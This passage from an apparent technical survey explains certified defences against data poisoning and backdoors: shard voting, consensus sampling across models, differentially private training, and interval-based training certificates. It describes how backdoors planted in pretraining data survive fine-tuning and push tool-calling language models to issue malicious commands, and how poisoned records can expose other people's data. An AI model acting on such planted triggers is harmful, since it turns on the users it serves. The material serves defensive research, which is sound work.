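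If the attacker has also changed labels, the proof doesn't cover the damage from the wrong labels, because it compares the result with a dataset that still contains those labels but no trigger words. The method also discards most of a text's meaning. A seventh of a review's words, in a fixed order, may be enough to tell whether the reviewer liked the film, but a model trained on such fragments could not write a coherent answer.

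### The shared base model

The largest gap in certificates for language models is the data that the developer didn't divide. All 500 tool-calling models started from the same copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. If somebody poisoned the web text on which that model was originally trained, the backdoor may be present in every voter, since Hu and colleagues found that backdoors from pretraining can survive several stages of clean fine-tuning. A unanimous vote for the malicious command would receive the maximum certificate. That certificate would be correct, because no small change to the fine-tuning data would alter the answer, but it wouldn't protect against this attack.

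Pretraining a separate base model for each shard would close the gap, but the models would be tiny. A more practical option is to combine a few models from different developers. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a method whose proof does not depend on how the models were trained. The user only needs to be able to sample answers from each model and calculate the probability each model assigns to a given answer.

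Suppose there are $n$ models and the user believes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer $y$ from it. It sorts the probabilities that all the models give to $y$ from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}(y)$ to $p_{(n)}(y)$, and accepts the answer with probability

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{(i)}(y)}$$

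If the algorithm rejects $R$ answers in a row, it gives no answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average chance among the $s$ safest models.

Suppose one of three models has a backdoor. On a prompt with the trigger, it issues a malicious command with probability 0.9, while each of the other two would do so with probability one in a million. With $s=2$, each time the algorithm draws the command, it accepts it with probability about three in a million. Over ten rounds, the probability that it outputs the command is at most one in 100,000. To defeat this, an attacker has to plant the same backdoor in at least two of the three models. That may be easier than it sounds, because developers train on much of the same public web text, and a document that gets into one company's corpus may also get into its rivals'.

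The algorithm can reject almost everything even when both models are harmless, because they can phrase the same answer so differently that each assigns a very low probability to the other's wording. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation for language models and leave increasing the overlap between the models' outputs mostly to later research. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that records how often the algorithm accepts answers and uses this to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task. The variant aims to keep giving answers when some models misbehave.

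*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation that voting requires. The method fine-tunes a separate model on each supplier's data and has these models write new training answers together, keeping only what they agree on. It then trains a single new model on those answers, and only this model has to run when a user asks a question. In one test, two datasets both taught models to end their answers with a joke, but each also taught a different unwanted opening word. The final model kept the joke in 301 of 320 answers and never used either word.

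This is an experimental result without a certificate. A voting guarantee would carry over to the final model only if no permitted change to the data could alter any of the prompts or answers that model trains on. Narang and colleagues also point out that a dishonest supplier can corrupt every record it delivers, which is a problem for certificates that count records. A developer could give each supplier its own shard so that the certificate counts suppliers instead, but few developers have enough suppliers for a large radius. The method also still relies on a shared base model. Under one of its rules, the models use the base model's probabilities whenever they disagree about the direction of a change, which would preserve any backdoor already in the base model.

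## Limiting each record's effect with clipping and noise

A vote among shards confines each record to one model, but the developer then has to run many models. Training can also limit a record's influence within a single model by capping how much each record changes the weights and adding random noise to mask the remaining effect. This can satisfy differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006 for analyzing data about individuals. They designed it for confidentiality, but it also gives some protection against poisoning.

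### What ε and δ limit

Let $M$ be a training procedure that uses randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call $M$ $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

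An outcome is a complete set of final weights, and $S$ can be any collection of outcomes, such as all those that make the model give a certain wrong answer. The data are fixed, so the probabilities come from the randomness of training. Apart from the small allowance $\delta$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is the largest factor by which one record can multiply the probability of any outcome. That factor is about 1.1 for $\varepsilon=0.1$, 2.7 for $\varepsilon=1$ and almost 3,000 for $\varepsilon=8$. At $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=0$, no record would have any effect, so the model could learn nothing.

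Abadi and colleagues describe $\delta$ as the probability that the plain $\varepsilon$ guarantee fails, and prefer a value smaller than one divided by the number of records. A larger value would allow procedures that are clearly not private. For example, a procedure that published each record in full with probability $\delta$ would satisfy the definition even with $\varepsilon=0$. With a million records and $\delta=0.001$, it would expose about a thousand people.

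Two properties make the definition practical. According to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), composition lets a developer add up the privacy loss from several analyses of the same data, and post-processing means that no computation on the output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the data again. A developer can therefore publish the weights of a privately trained model, and the model's outputs will have the same guarantee.

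### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

Abadi and colleagues get this guarantee with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which limits each record's influence at every training step. They reject the more obvious approach of training normally and adding noise to the final weights, because nobody has a tight bound on how far one record can move the final weights of a deep network, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model.

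At each step, the program forms a batch by including every record independently with a small probability $q$. It computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record in the batch and clips it to a chosen maximum length $C$:

$$\bar g_i=\frac{g_i}{\max\left(1,\ \|g_i\|/C\right)}$$

A gradient shorter than $C$ stays as it is, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length $C$. With $C=1$, the program divides a gradient of length 12 by 12. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds noise, and updates the weights:

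$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\frac{\alpha}{b}\left(\sum_i \bar g_i+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $b$ is the expected batch size, and $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. The last term is a separate random number for each weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma C$.

Adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most $C$. With $\sigma=4$, this is a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, so someone who saw the noisy sum would learn very little about whether the record was in the batch. Clipping must come before summing. Many developers clip the average gradient to keep training stable, but by then one record with a huge gradient may already have determined the direction of the whole update.

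Each step still reveals a little, and privacy accounting calculates the total. Adding up the values of $\varepsilon$ over thousands of steps gives a very loose bound. Most steps don't use a given record, which reduces the loss per step roughly in proportion to $q$. The noise is also independent at each step, so the total loss grows with the square root of the number of steps rather than with the number itself. Abadi and colleagues used both facts in their moments accountant, which tracks the distribution, over possible outcomes, of the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities with and without the record.

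In their example, each batch contains 1% of the data on average, $\sigma$ is 4, $\delta$ is 0.00001 and training lasts 10,000 steps. For this run, the best earlier theorem gave $\varepsilon\approx9.34$ and the moments accountant gave $\varepsilon\approx1.26$. Researchers have since tightened the analysis further, as *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) describes.

### How well a membership test can do

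The confidentiality guarantee follows almost directly from the definition. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tests the finished model for traces of one record. Let $S$ be the set of weights for which his test gives the answer "yes". If the record was in the data, the probability of "yes" is the test's true-positive rate (TPR), and if it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Substituting these into the definition gives

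$$\text{TPR}\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta$$

The derivation assumes nothing about how the test works, the attacker's computing power or what else he knows. Abadi and colleagues even allow him to control every other record in the training set.

Suppose the attacker mistakes only 0.1% of non-members for members. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, he can detect at most 0.27% of members. If half the people he tests are members, at most 73% of his positive answers are right. With $\varepsilon=8$, the upper bound on detection is 298%, which has no effect because it exceeds 100%. Applying the definition with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged gives a second bound, but it is still 99.97%.

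The limit on detection depends heavily on the accounting. In the example above, $\varepsilon=9.34$ gives no useful limit at this false-positive rate, while $\varepsilon=1.26$ limits the detection rate to 0.35%.

### Noise in the vote

A developer can also leave training unchanged and add the noise to predictions. Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), which Papernot and colleagues published in 2017, starts like Deep Partition Aggregation but adds random noise to each label's vote count before picking the winner.

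In the earlier example of 50 models, "cat" had 31 votes, "dog" 12 and "frog" 7. One record can move one vote, which changes two counts by one each. If the noise added to each count comes from a Laplace distribution (sharply peaked at zero, with long tails) with scale 4, a single answer satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0$. "Cat" still wins about 98% of the time, because its lead is much larger than the noise. In a close vote, the noise would often change the winner, which is intended because one person's record might have decided the result.

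The method works with any kind of model and needs no clipping, but every answer uses up some of the guarantee. By simple addition, 100 answers would bring the total to $\varepsilon=50$. The developer therefore lets the noisy vote label a limited number of public inputs and trains a new model on those labels. Because of post-processing, this model can answer any number of questions at no further cost to privacy. The developer must have suitable public inputs, and small shards reduce accuracy here too. (A proven bound on how far one record can move the weights, of the kind *Abstract Gradient Training* computes, offers another way to decide how much noise a private prediction needs.)

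### The same bound against poisoning

Differential privacy limits what a record can reveal by limiting what it can change, and an attacker who inserts a poisoned record is also trying to change something. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this observation into a guarantee. Let $S$ now be the set of weights that would count as a failure, such as all those with which a fraud detector approves a certain invoice. An attacker who changes $k$ records moves from the clean dataset to the poisoned one in $k$ steps of one record each, and the definition applies to every step. With $\delta=0$, this gives

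$$\Pr[\text{failure after } k \text{ changes}]\ \le\ e^{k\varepsilon}\ \Pr[\text{failure on clean data}]$$

This extension to several records is called group privacy. If training on clean data fails with 1% probability and $\varepsilon=0.5$, then changing four records can raise that probability to at most 7.4%. A positive $\delta$ adds a term that also grows exponentially with $k$, the number of changed records. Replacing a record counts as two changes if the guarantee covers only insertions and deletions.

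The table applies both bounds to several values of $\varepsilon$, leaving out $\delta$.

| ε | Members detectable at 0.1% false positives | Changes for which a 1% failure rate provably stays below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 39 |
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 7 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 3 |
| 2 | 0.74% | 1 |
| 8 | no useful limit | 0 |

Protection weakens quickly as records are added because their factors multiply. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the guarantee allows ten records to multiply the probability of a failure by up to 148, and 20 records by up to 22,000. For the 250 documents in the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues, the allowed factor has 55 digits. To keep a one-in-a-million failure below 1% against 250 insertions, a developer would need $\varepsilon$ of about 0.037, far below anything reported for a useful language model. A certificate from a vote, by contrast, is absolute up to its radius and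 guarantees nothing beyond it.

Ma and colleagues also state the result as the number of records an attacker has to change. When $\delta=0$, dividing a non-negative expected cost by $\tau$ takes at least $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\tau$ changes, so halving the cost at $\varepsilon=0.1$ takes at least seven. No finite number of changes can bring the cost to zero, because the required number grows without limit as $\tau$ increases. When $\delta$ is positive, a finite number might be enough.

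Ma and colleagues then attacked private versions of two simple models, logistic and ridge regression. Their attacker knew the data and the training method but not the random noise, and used gradient descent to find the most damaging changes. One attack tried to pull a classifier's weights towards a chosen target and was scored by their squared distance from it. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 317 training points, changing ten points left the score at 3.43, and changing all of them lowered it to 1.20. The theorem would have allowed 317 changes to reduce the score by a factor of more than ten trillion. Ma and colleagues suggest that their attack may be too weak, or that the bound is loose because it uses nothing about the learner except $\varepsilon$.

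The bound is certainly loose in one respect, because a single value of $\varepsilon$ discards most of the information the privacy accountant computes. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the full relationship between $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to derive tighter certificates for individual predictions.

### Poison that exposes other people's records

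An attacker may also poison a dataset to learn about the other records in it. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that inserting a few records can make a model leak much more about other people's records.

The attacker wants a dataset in which the target record's presence makes as much difference to the model as possible. Adding exact copies of the target would not help, because the model would then fit the target well whether or not the original was in the data. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a nearest-neighbour classifier that labels an input by majority vote among the five most similar training records. The attacker inserts four copies of the target, two with the right label and two with a wrong one, and a fifth, slightly altered record with the wrong label. If the target is in the data, it and the four copies are the nearest five, and the right label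 wins by three votes to two. If it is absent, the altered record takes its place and the wrong label wins. A single query on the target therefore reveals with certainty whether it was in the data.

The idea also works on neural networks, though the results are rarely as clean. On CIFAR10, Tramèr and colleagues inserted eight poisoned images for a chosen target, 0.02% of the training set. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their test then detected 59% of members, up from 7%. In a language experiment, adding 64 poisoned sentences to a corpus of Wikipedia text reduced the median number of guesses needed to recover a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230. Poisoning had the greatest effect on the records that had been safest, so having unremarkable data does not reliably protect a person.

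Those models were trained without differential privacy, which would have kept its confidentiality guarantee despite the poisoning. The definition covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record, including pairs where both datasets contain the attacker's records and only the victim's record differs. With $\varepsilon=1$, an attack with a 0.1% false-positive rate detects the victim's record at most 0.27% of the time, however many records the attacker inserts. Protection against changed predictions, however, does weaken as the attacker inserts more records.

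The guarantee covers individual records, not facts about the dataset as a whole. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) gives the example of several small companies that pool their emails to train a spam filter. One company contributes poisoned data to learn whether the others' emails are mostly negative in tone, which could reveal that business is bad. With about 10% poisoned data and access only to the predicted labels, the paper's attacks distinguished high from low frequencies of a chosen property more than 90% of the time. Differential privacy does not prevent such attacks, as Chase et al. point out. A fact about thousands of emails doesn't depend on any one of them, and the bound $e^{k\varepsilon}$ for a group of $k$ records is too large to be useful when $k$ is in the thousands.

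### Language models trained with differential privacy

When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, it described the model as the largest language model with public weights trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that the model has one billion parameters and a privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon\le2$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$. In 2026, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues still used it as their example of private pretraining.

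DP-SGD takes so much computation mostly because it needs large batches. It adds noise to every weight, so the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, while clipping limits each record's gradient to length $C$. VaultGemma's noise multiplier was 0.614, which across a billion weights gives noise about 19,400 times as long as $C$. Averaging over a batch of 1,000 sequences would reduce the noise to about 19 times $C$, but the average gradient can be no longer than $C$. The developers used batches of about 518,000 sequences, which reduced the noise to roughly 4% of $C$. They also shortened each sequence to 1,024 tokens to make batches of this size practical. Over 100,000 steps, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, compared with the usual rule of 20 per parameter.

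The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019. The first three rows come from VaultGemma's developers. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), in which the models wrote encyclopedia articles and another model checked each claim against the real article.

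| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Supported claims, articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Supported claims, articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

VaultGemma's developers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. The most discouraging result is that VaultGemma and GPT-2 did about equally well on Wikipedia science articles written after 2020, even though VaultGemma had probably trained on them and GPT-2 could not have.

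The guarantee of $\varepsilon\le2$ also protects less than it may appear to, because it applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person or a document. Some documents appear up to seven times in the training mixture, and *VaultGemma* states that repeated sequences count as separate units. By group privacy, the guarantee weakens with each repetition. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can detect at most 0.74% of sequences that occur once. The limit rises to about 5.5% for text that occurs in two sequences and 40% for three, and there is no useful limit for four or more. For most sources, the developers included each document fewer than three times, but a secret quoted on many web pages has hardly any proven protection. Against poisoning, the guarantee covers at most one or two inserted sequences.

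Developers more often apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, which takes less compute. This leaves the base model's training data unprotected, and *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with a privacy unit of 512 tokens. They chose GPT-J because its pretraining data end in 2020, so they could test it on later articles. On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning reached 33.8% with $\varepsilon=16$ and 31.6% with $\varepsilon=8$, so at the stricter setting the model learned nothing measurable from these articles. Neither setting gives a useful limit on membership tests at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

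Ramesh and colleagues found that a private model generates more false statements, as well as reproducing fewer rare facts. The noise spreads the model's probability over more possible next words, some of which make the statement false. The researchers also trained GPT-2 on made-up facts that recurred at different rates. With $\varepsilon$ of 13 or less, the model failed to learn even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. These facts amounted to only 580 examples per pass, and private training works much better on large datasets, so fewer repetitions could be enough in a real corpus.

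Larger models face a further difficulty. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, compared the strength of noise and gradient by the most that each can stretch an input to a layer. For a layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, the ratio of noise to gradient is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma}{b}\left(\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}+\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}}\right)$$

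Making every layer four times as wide doubles the ratio unless the batch also doubles. The change in width also disrupts a common way to save money, which is to find a good learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Wang and colleagues make this reuse possible again by adjusting the small model's noise and clipping until its ratio matches the large model's in every layer. They tested the method on networks up to GPT-2. It makes private training cheaper to tune, which helps because the results depend heavily on the settings. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists the clipping length, noise, learning rate and batch size among these settings. However, the method does not reduce the noise that a given $\varepsilon$ requires in the large model.

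### Measuring the leakage

The proven $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on leakage, and an audit looks for a lower bound by attacking the training procedure. Rearranging the membership inequality gives

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

so any test that works well proves that $\varepsilon$ is at least a certain size. The poisoned CIFAR10 models in *Truth Serum* allowed 59% detection at 0.1% false positives. If those rates are accurate, no procedure with $\varepsilon$ below 6.4 could have produced them.

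Poisoning attacks can also be used to audit privacy claims. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) uses new poisoning attacks to investigate whether DP-SGD is more private in practice than its analysis guarantees, and credits Ma and colleagues with the connection between poisoning and differential privacy. Suppose a developer claims $\varepsilon=0.5$ with a negligible $\delta$, and an auditor finds that four poisoned records raise the probability of some outcome from 1% to 20%. Group privacy would allow a rise to only 7.4%, so the claim is false and the program probably contains an error. The results imply an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\ln(20)/4\approx0.75$.

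An audit that finds little leakage is harder to interpret, partly because the attack may have been weak. The accounting for DP-SGD also assumes that the attacker sees the noisy update at every step, but a real attacker usually sees only the finished model. An auditor without those updates may measure less leakage than the proof allows, even if the proof is exact.

Audits of this kind also take many training runs, because the auditor has to estimate small probabilities. If the auditor does 1,000 runs with the target record and 1,000 without it, and the test is right every time, the auditor can conclude, with 95% confidence for each rate, only that the false-positive rate is below about 0.3% and the true-positive rate is above about 99.7%. These bounds prove that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 5.8. This is the most that 2,000 runs can prove by this method, and pretraining a language model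 that many times is impractical.

VaultGemma's developers used a test that needs less computation on their single finished model. They took about a million samples of the training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted a continuation as memorised if it differed from the original by no more than 10%. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but they did detect some in every earlier Gemma model they tested. This result is consistent with the guarantee, but the test is much easier to pass than membership inference, because a model's outputs can reveal that a text was in its training data even if the model can't reproduce the text.

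## Bounding every model that altered data could produce

Differential privacy adds noise to limit one record's influence, whatever the other records are. A developer can instead compute a limit for one particular dataset and training run. *Abstract Gradient Training* does this by tracking a set of models through training. After each step, the set contains every model that any permitted change to the data could have produced. When training ends, a program checks the desired property over the entire final set. The certificate applies to a single model and requires no vote or added noise.

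As before, let $M$ be the training procedure, $\mathcal{T}(D)$ the datasets the attacker could produce, and $J$ a measure of damage. If a set $\Theta$ contains $M(D')$ for every $D'$ in $\mathcal{T}(D)$, then

$$\max_{D'\in\mathcal{T}(D)} J\big(M(D')\big)\ \le\ \max_{\theta\in\Theta} J(\theta)$$

The model trained on the most damaging dataset is in $\Theta$, so searching $\Theta$ for the worst weights gives a bound that is never too low. The search may also find worse weights that no dataset produces, in which case the bound is too high.

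Computing such a set requires assuming that training on the altered data would use the same data order, starting weights and hyperparameters (such as the learning rate, batch size and number of steps) as training on the original data. A certificate therefore covers one random seed, and a developer who retrains with another seed has to compute a new one.

### Two steps by hand

For example, suppose a model with a single weight $w$ predicts $wx$ and has the loss $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$, so the gradient is $(wx-y)x$. The training set has four identical records with $x=y=1$, so each clean gradient is $w-1$ and training moves $w$ towards 1. Training starts at $w=0$ with a learning rate of 0.5 and uses all four records at every step. The attacker may replace one record with anything, but training clips every gradient to between −2 and 2.

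At the first step, the three clean gradients are −1 each and the replaced one is between −2 and 2. The average is therefore between −1.25 and −0.25, which puts $w$ between 0.125 and 0.625 after the step. A replacement example with $x=1$ reaches the lower end if $y=-5$ and the upper end if $y=5$.

For the second step, interval arithmetic treats $w$ and the gradients as separate quantities, each with its own range. With $w$ in $[0.125, 0.625]$, a clean gradient is in $[-0.875, -0.375]$. Adding three of these to the attacker's gradient and dividing by four gives an average in $[-1.156, 0.219]$, and therefore

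$$w\in[\,0.125-0.5\times 0.219,\ \ 0.625+0.5\times 1.156\,]\approx[0.016,\ 1.203]$$

The upper end combines the largest possible $w$ with clean gradients computed at the smallest possible $w$. No single training run can do both. If $g$ is the attacker's gradient, the real update is

$$w_2 = w_1-\frac{3(w_1-1)+g}{8} = 0.625\,w_1+0.375-\frac{g}{8}$$

which gives a true range of about $[0.203, 1.016]$. The interval is still sound, because it contains this range, but it is almost half as wide again.

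The error compounds because each step starts from the previous step's inflated interval:

| Step | True range of $w$ | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 to 0.625 | 0.125 to 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.203 to 1.016 | 0.016 to 1.203 |
| 3 | 0.252 to 1.260 | −0.311 to 1.822 |
| 5 | 0.302 to 1.508 | −1.705 to 3.515 |

A higher $w$ leads to gradients that pull it back, so the true range never becomes wider than 4/3. Interval arithmetic treats $w$ and its gradient as if they varied independently, so it multiplies the width by 1.375 and adds 0.5 at each step, until clipping limits the growth to 2 per step. If the developer wants to prove that the prediction for $x=1$ is positive, intervals can do so only for the first two steps, even though it is true after every step.

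### From one weight to a network

In a network, the program computes a range for every unit's output, layer by layer, then works backwards to get a range for every record's gradient. It combines the gradient ranges into a range for the average gradient, using a rule that depends on what the attacker can do.

If the attacker can remove $n$ records, the highest possible average gradient for a given weight comes from leaving out the $n$ records with the lowest gradients for that weight. If the attacker can replace records, the upper bound substitutes the clipping limit for those $n$ gradients. Training must therefore clip gradients, since one record could otherwise have an unlimited effect. It clips each component of the gradient separately, which suits intervals better than the limit on the gradient's total length used in differentially private training. If the attacker can only alter records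 within a stated distance, the upper bound adds the $n$ largest increases that such alterations could cause.

The program applies these rules to each weight separately, so its bounds may combine the effect of altering one record on the first weight with the effect of altering a different record on the second, even when the attacker can alter only one. The bounds also allow for $n$ altered records in every batch. Both simplifications are sound. They loosen the bounds, but usually keep the added computation below twice the normal training time.

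### Tighter sets and what they cost

A more precise method tracks how quantities depend on one another. A polytope, a region described by linear inequalities, can express that two weights cannot both be at their maximum. In the one-weight example, every relationship is linear, so linear inequalities covering both steps would give the exact range. Real networks multiply weights by the outputs of earlier layers, and a linear program must replace these products with looser linear limits. It also replaces yes-or-no choices, such as whether the attacker alters a record, with fractions. A mixed-integer program can represent both the choices and the products exactly, but solving one may take exponentially long.

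Sosnin and colleagues compared the methods on 128 points in two interlocking half-moons, where the attacker could flip one label. The model had ten weights and trained for 14 steps. The table gives the sum of the widths of the ten ranges, with computing time in brackets. The program reduced the result to separate ranges after every step for the middle column, and handled all 14 steps as one problem for the last column.

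| Method | One step at a time | Whole run at once |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 (2 seconds) | not applicable |
| Linear program | 311.3 (1 minute) | 207.7 (3 minutes) |
| Quadratic program without integers | 296.4 (74 minutes) | 201.9 (9 hours) |
| Mixed-integer linear program | 207.5 (6 minutes) | 16.6 (2.5 hours) |
| Mixed-integer quadratic program | 198.5 (5 minutes) | 15.3 (54 minutes) |

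Most of the improvement comes from treating yes-or-no choices exactly while also considering the whole run at once. Doing only one of these leaves the total width near 200. Splitting the run into windows of up to five steps was a poor compromise for the mixed-integer quadratic program because it took 15 hours and gave a total width of 52.2.

Only 128 flips were possible, so Sosnin and colleagues could check their bounds by retraining the model for each one. For every weight, some flip reached each end of the range that the tightest method gave. They could still certify slightly fewer predictions than stayed the same under every flip, because separate ranges for each weight allow combinations of weights that no single flip produces.

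Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz developed closely related certificates in 2024, which Sosnin and colleagues describe as a special case of their framework. Lorenz and colleagues first used intervals and then a mixed-integer program for one training step at a time. They assume an attacker who can alter every training record, but only within a limited distance. The half-moon results suggest how much precision the one-step approach can lose, though they were obtained under a different threat model.

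The exact method that Sosnin and colleagues published in 2026 uses a solver to compute the worst damage directly, without computing the set of final weights. It can also find the attack that causes that damage. On 320 diabetes records, they let an attacker shift 50 of the target values by up to 0.5 to keep training from settling, and the best attack made the training loss oscillate. But the number of constraints grows with the number of training steps and with the square of each layer's width, so only intervals are currently feasible for networks of practical size.

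### Results on larger problems

Sosnin and colleagues used intervals for all their larger experiments. The poisoning studies first appeared in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), and the film-review study comes from their work on private prediction.

| Task | Part of the model with bounds | Batch size | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household power use | Whole network, one hidden layer of 50 units | 10,000 | 1 |
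| MNIST digits | Linear model on 32 features | 60,000 | 3 |
| Retinal scans, poisoning | Final dense layer | 6,000 | 2 |
| Steering angle from road images | Dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units | 10,000 | 2 |
| Film reviews | Network on GPT-2 features, one hidden layer of 100 units | All 40,000 reviews | 3 |

For household power use, the attacker could move each altered record only a small distance from its original values. The bounds on the prediction error were still informative when the attacker could alter all 10,000 records in each batch. The guarantees were weaker for wider and deeper networks but stronger for larger batches, because the same number of altered records then made up a smaller share of the data in each step.

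On MNIST, the attacker could flip labels but not change the images. When there were few flips, the method certified more than randomised smoothing, which predicts the majority answer over many randomly altered copies of the training data. But Deep Partition Aggregation, with 3,000 models, did better than the interval method at every number of flips tested. Training those models took about 20 hours, while the interval calculation took a few seconds. The interval calculation covered only three training steps (three passes in batches of 60,000). This matters because *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* reports that this kind of bound becomes useless within a few steps, especially with more than two classes.

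The retinal study gives the most practical result. The developer starts with a network that separates normal from abnormal scans but has never seen one type of abnormality, called drusen, and must decide whether to train on new drusen scans that might be poisoned. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 of the 3,000 drusen scans in each batch could have wrong labels. Below that number, training on the suspect scans is provably better than ignoring them. If the attacker could instead alter pixels by slightly more than 0.02, about 500 altered scans were enough to remove this guarantee.

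Certificates against backdoors, which also cover changes to the test image, were much weaker. Certified accuracy fell below 50% with changes of 0.009 per pixel, even with no poisoned training data. For the steering task, the error bound worsened as more labels could be altered, and depended strongly on how much each label could change.

The steering network is the deepest of these, with convolutional layers of 24, 36, 48 and 64 filters, but Sosnin and colleagues kept those layers fixed and computed bounds only for the dense layers. The film-review network is the largest for which they bounded every weight. It has about 77,000 weights, not counting the fixed GPT-2 model that supplies its inputs. The longest run was on the power data, where one pass through the two million records takes about 205 steps at the usual batch size. Sosnin and colleagues also used batches as small as 100, at which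 one pass would take about 20,000 steps, but smaller batches loosened the bounds. By comparison, VaultGemma has a billion weights and trained for 100,000 steps.

### Removing records

Removal gives the tightest bounds of any change Sosnin and colleagues tried, because the update can use only gradients already in the batch. In the one-weight example, removing one of four identical records changes nothing, so the interval after the first step is the single value 0.5. Replacement gives the loosest bounds, because it includes all the other changes as special cases.

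They suggest using removal certificates to keep a service running while deletion requests accumulate. Retraining can wait as long as there are fewer than $n$ requests and every answer has a certificate for $n$ removals. The certificate assumes that retraining uses the same seed and keeps the remaining records in their places in their original batches. The removal experiments used only a simple classifier on 3,000 half-moon points, so it is unclear how often answers in a real service could be certified.

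### Less noise for stable predictions

The same certificates can reduce the noise needed to keep a prediction private. Suppose a classifier outputs 0 or 1. The simplest private method adds noise to the output and reports 1 if the result is above 0.5. The noise has to hide the largest change that one record could cause in any dataset, which is 1. With a privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ of 1, the standard Laplace noise then flips the output 30% of the time.

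For most inputs, changing one record makes no difference at all. But a program cannot simply leave out the noise for those inputs, because the amount of noise itself depends on the data and could reveal a record. In 2007, Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith proposed smooth sensitivity, which also takes account of nearby datasets. Let $A^n$ be the largest change that one further replacement could cause, starting from any dataset within $n$ replacements of the real one. The smooth sensitivity is

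$$SS^{\beta}=\max_{n\ge 1}\ e^{-\beta n}A^n$$

where $\beta$ determines how quickly distant datasets lose importance. If a certificate proves that the prediction stays the same under $n'$ replacements, then $A^n$ is zero for every $n$ below $n'$, and the smooth sensitivity is at most $e^{-\beta n'}$. Sosnin and colleagues draw noise from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very long tails, with scale $6\,SS^{\beta}/\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ no greater than $\varepsilon/6$.

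With $\varepsilon=1$ and a certificate for 50 replacements, the scale is about 0.0014 and the noise flips the answer 0.09% of the time. Because the noise has long tails, the method beats ordinary noise at this $\varepsilon$ only if the certificate covers at least 13 replacements. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires a larger certificate.

Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on synthetic clusters, retinal scans and film reviews. Accuracy stayed close to the noiseless model's at values of $\varepsilon$ up to ten times smaller than with ordinary noise. The gain was largest when the classes were well separated or the dataset was large. The method did not help inputs near the boundary between the classes, because their predictions have no certificate.

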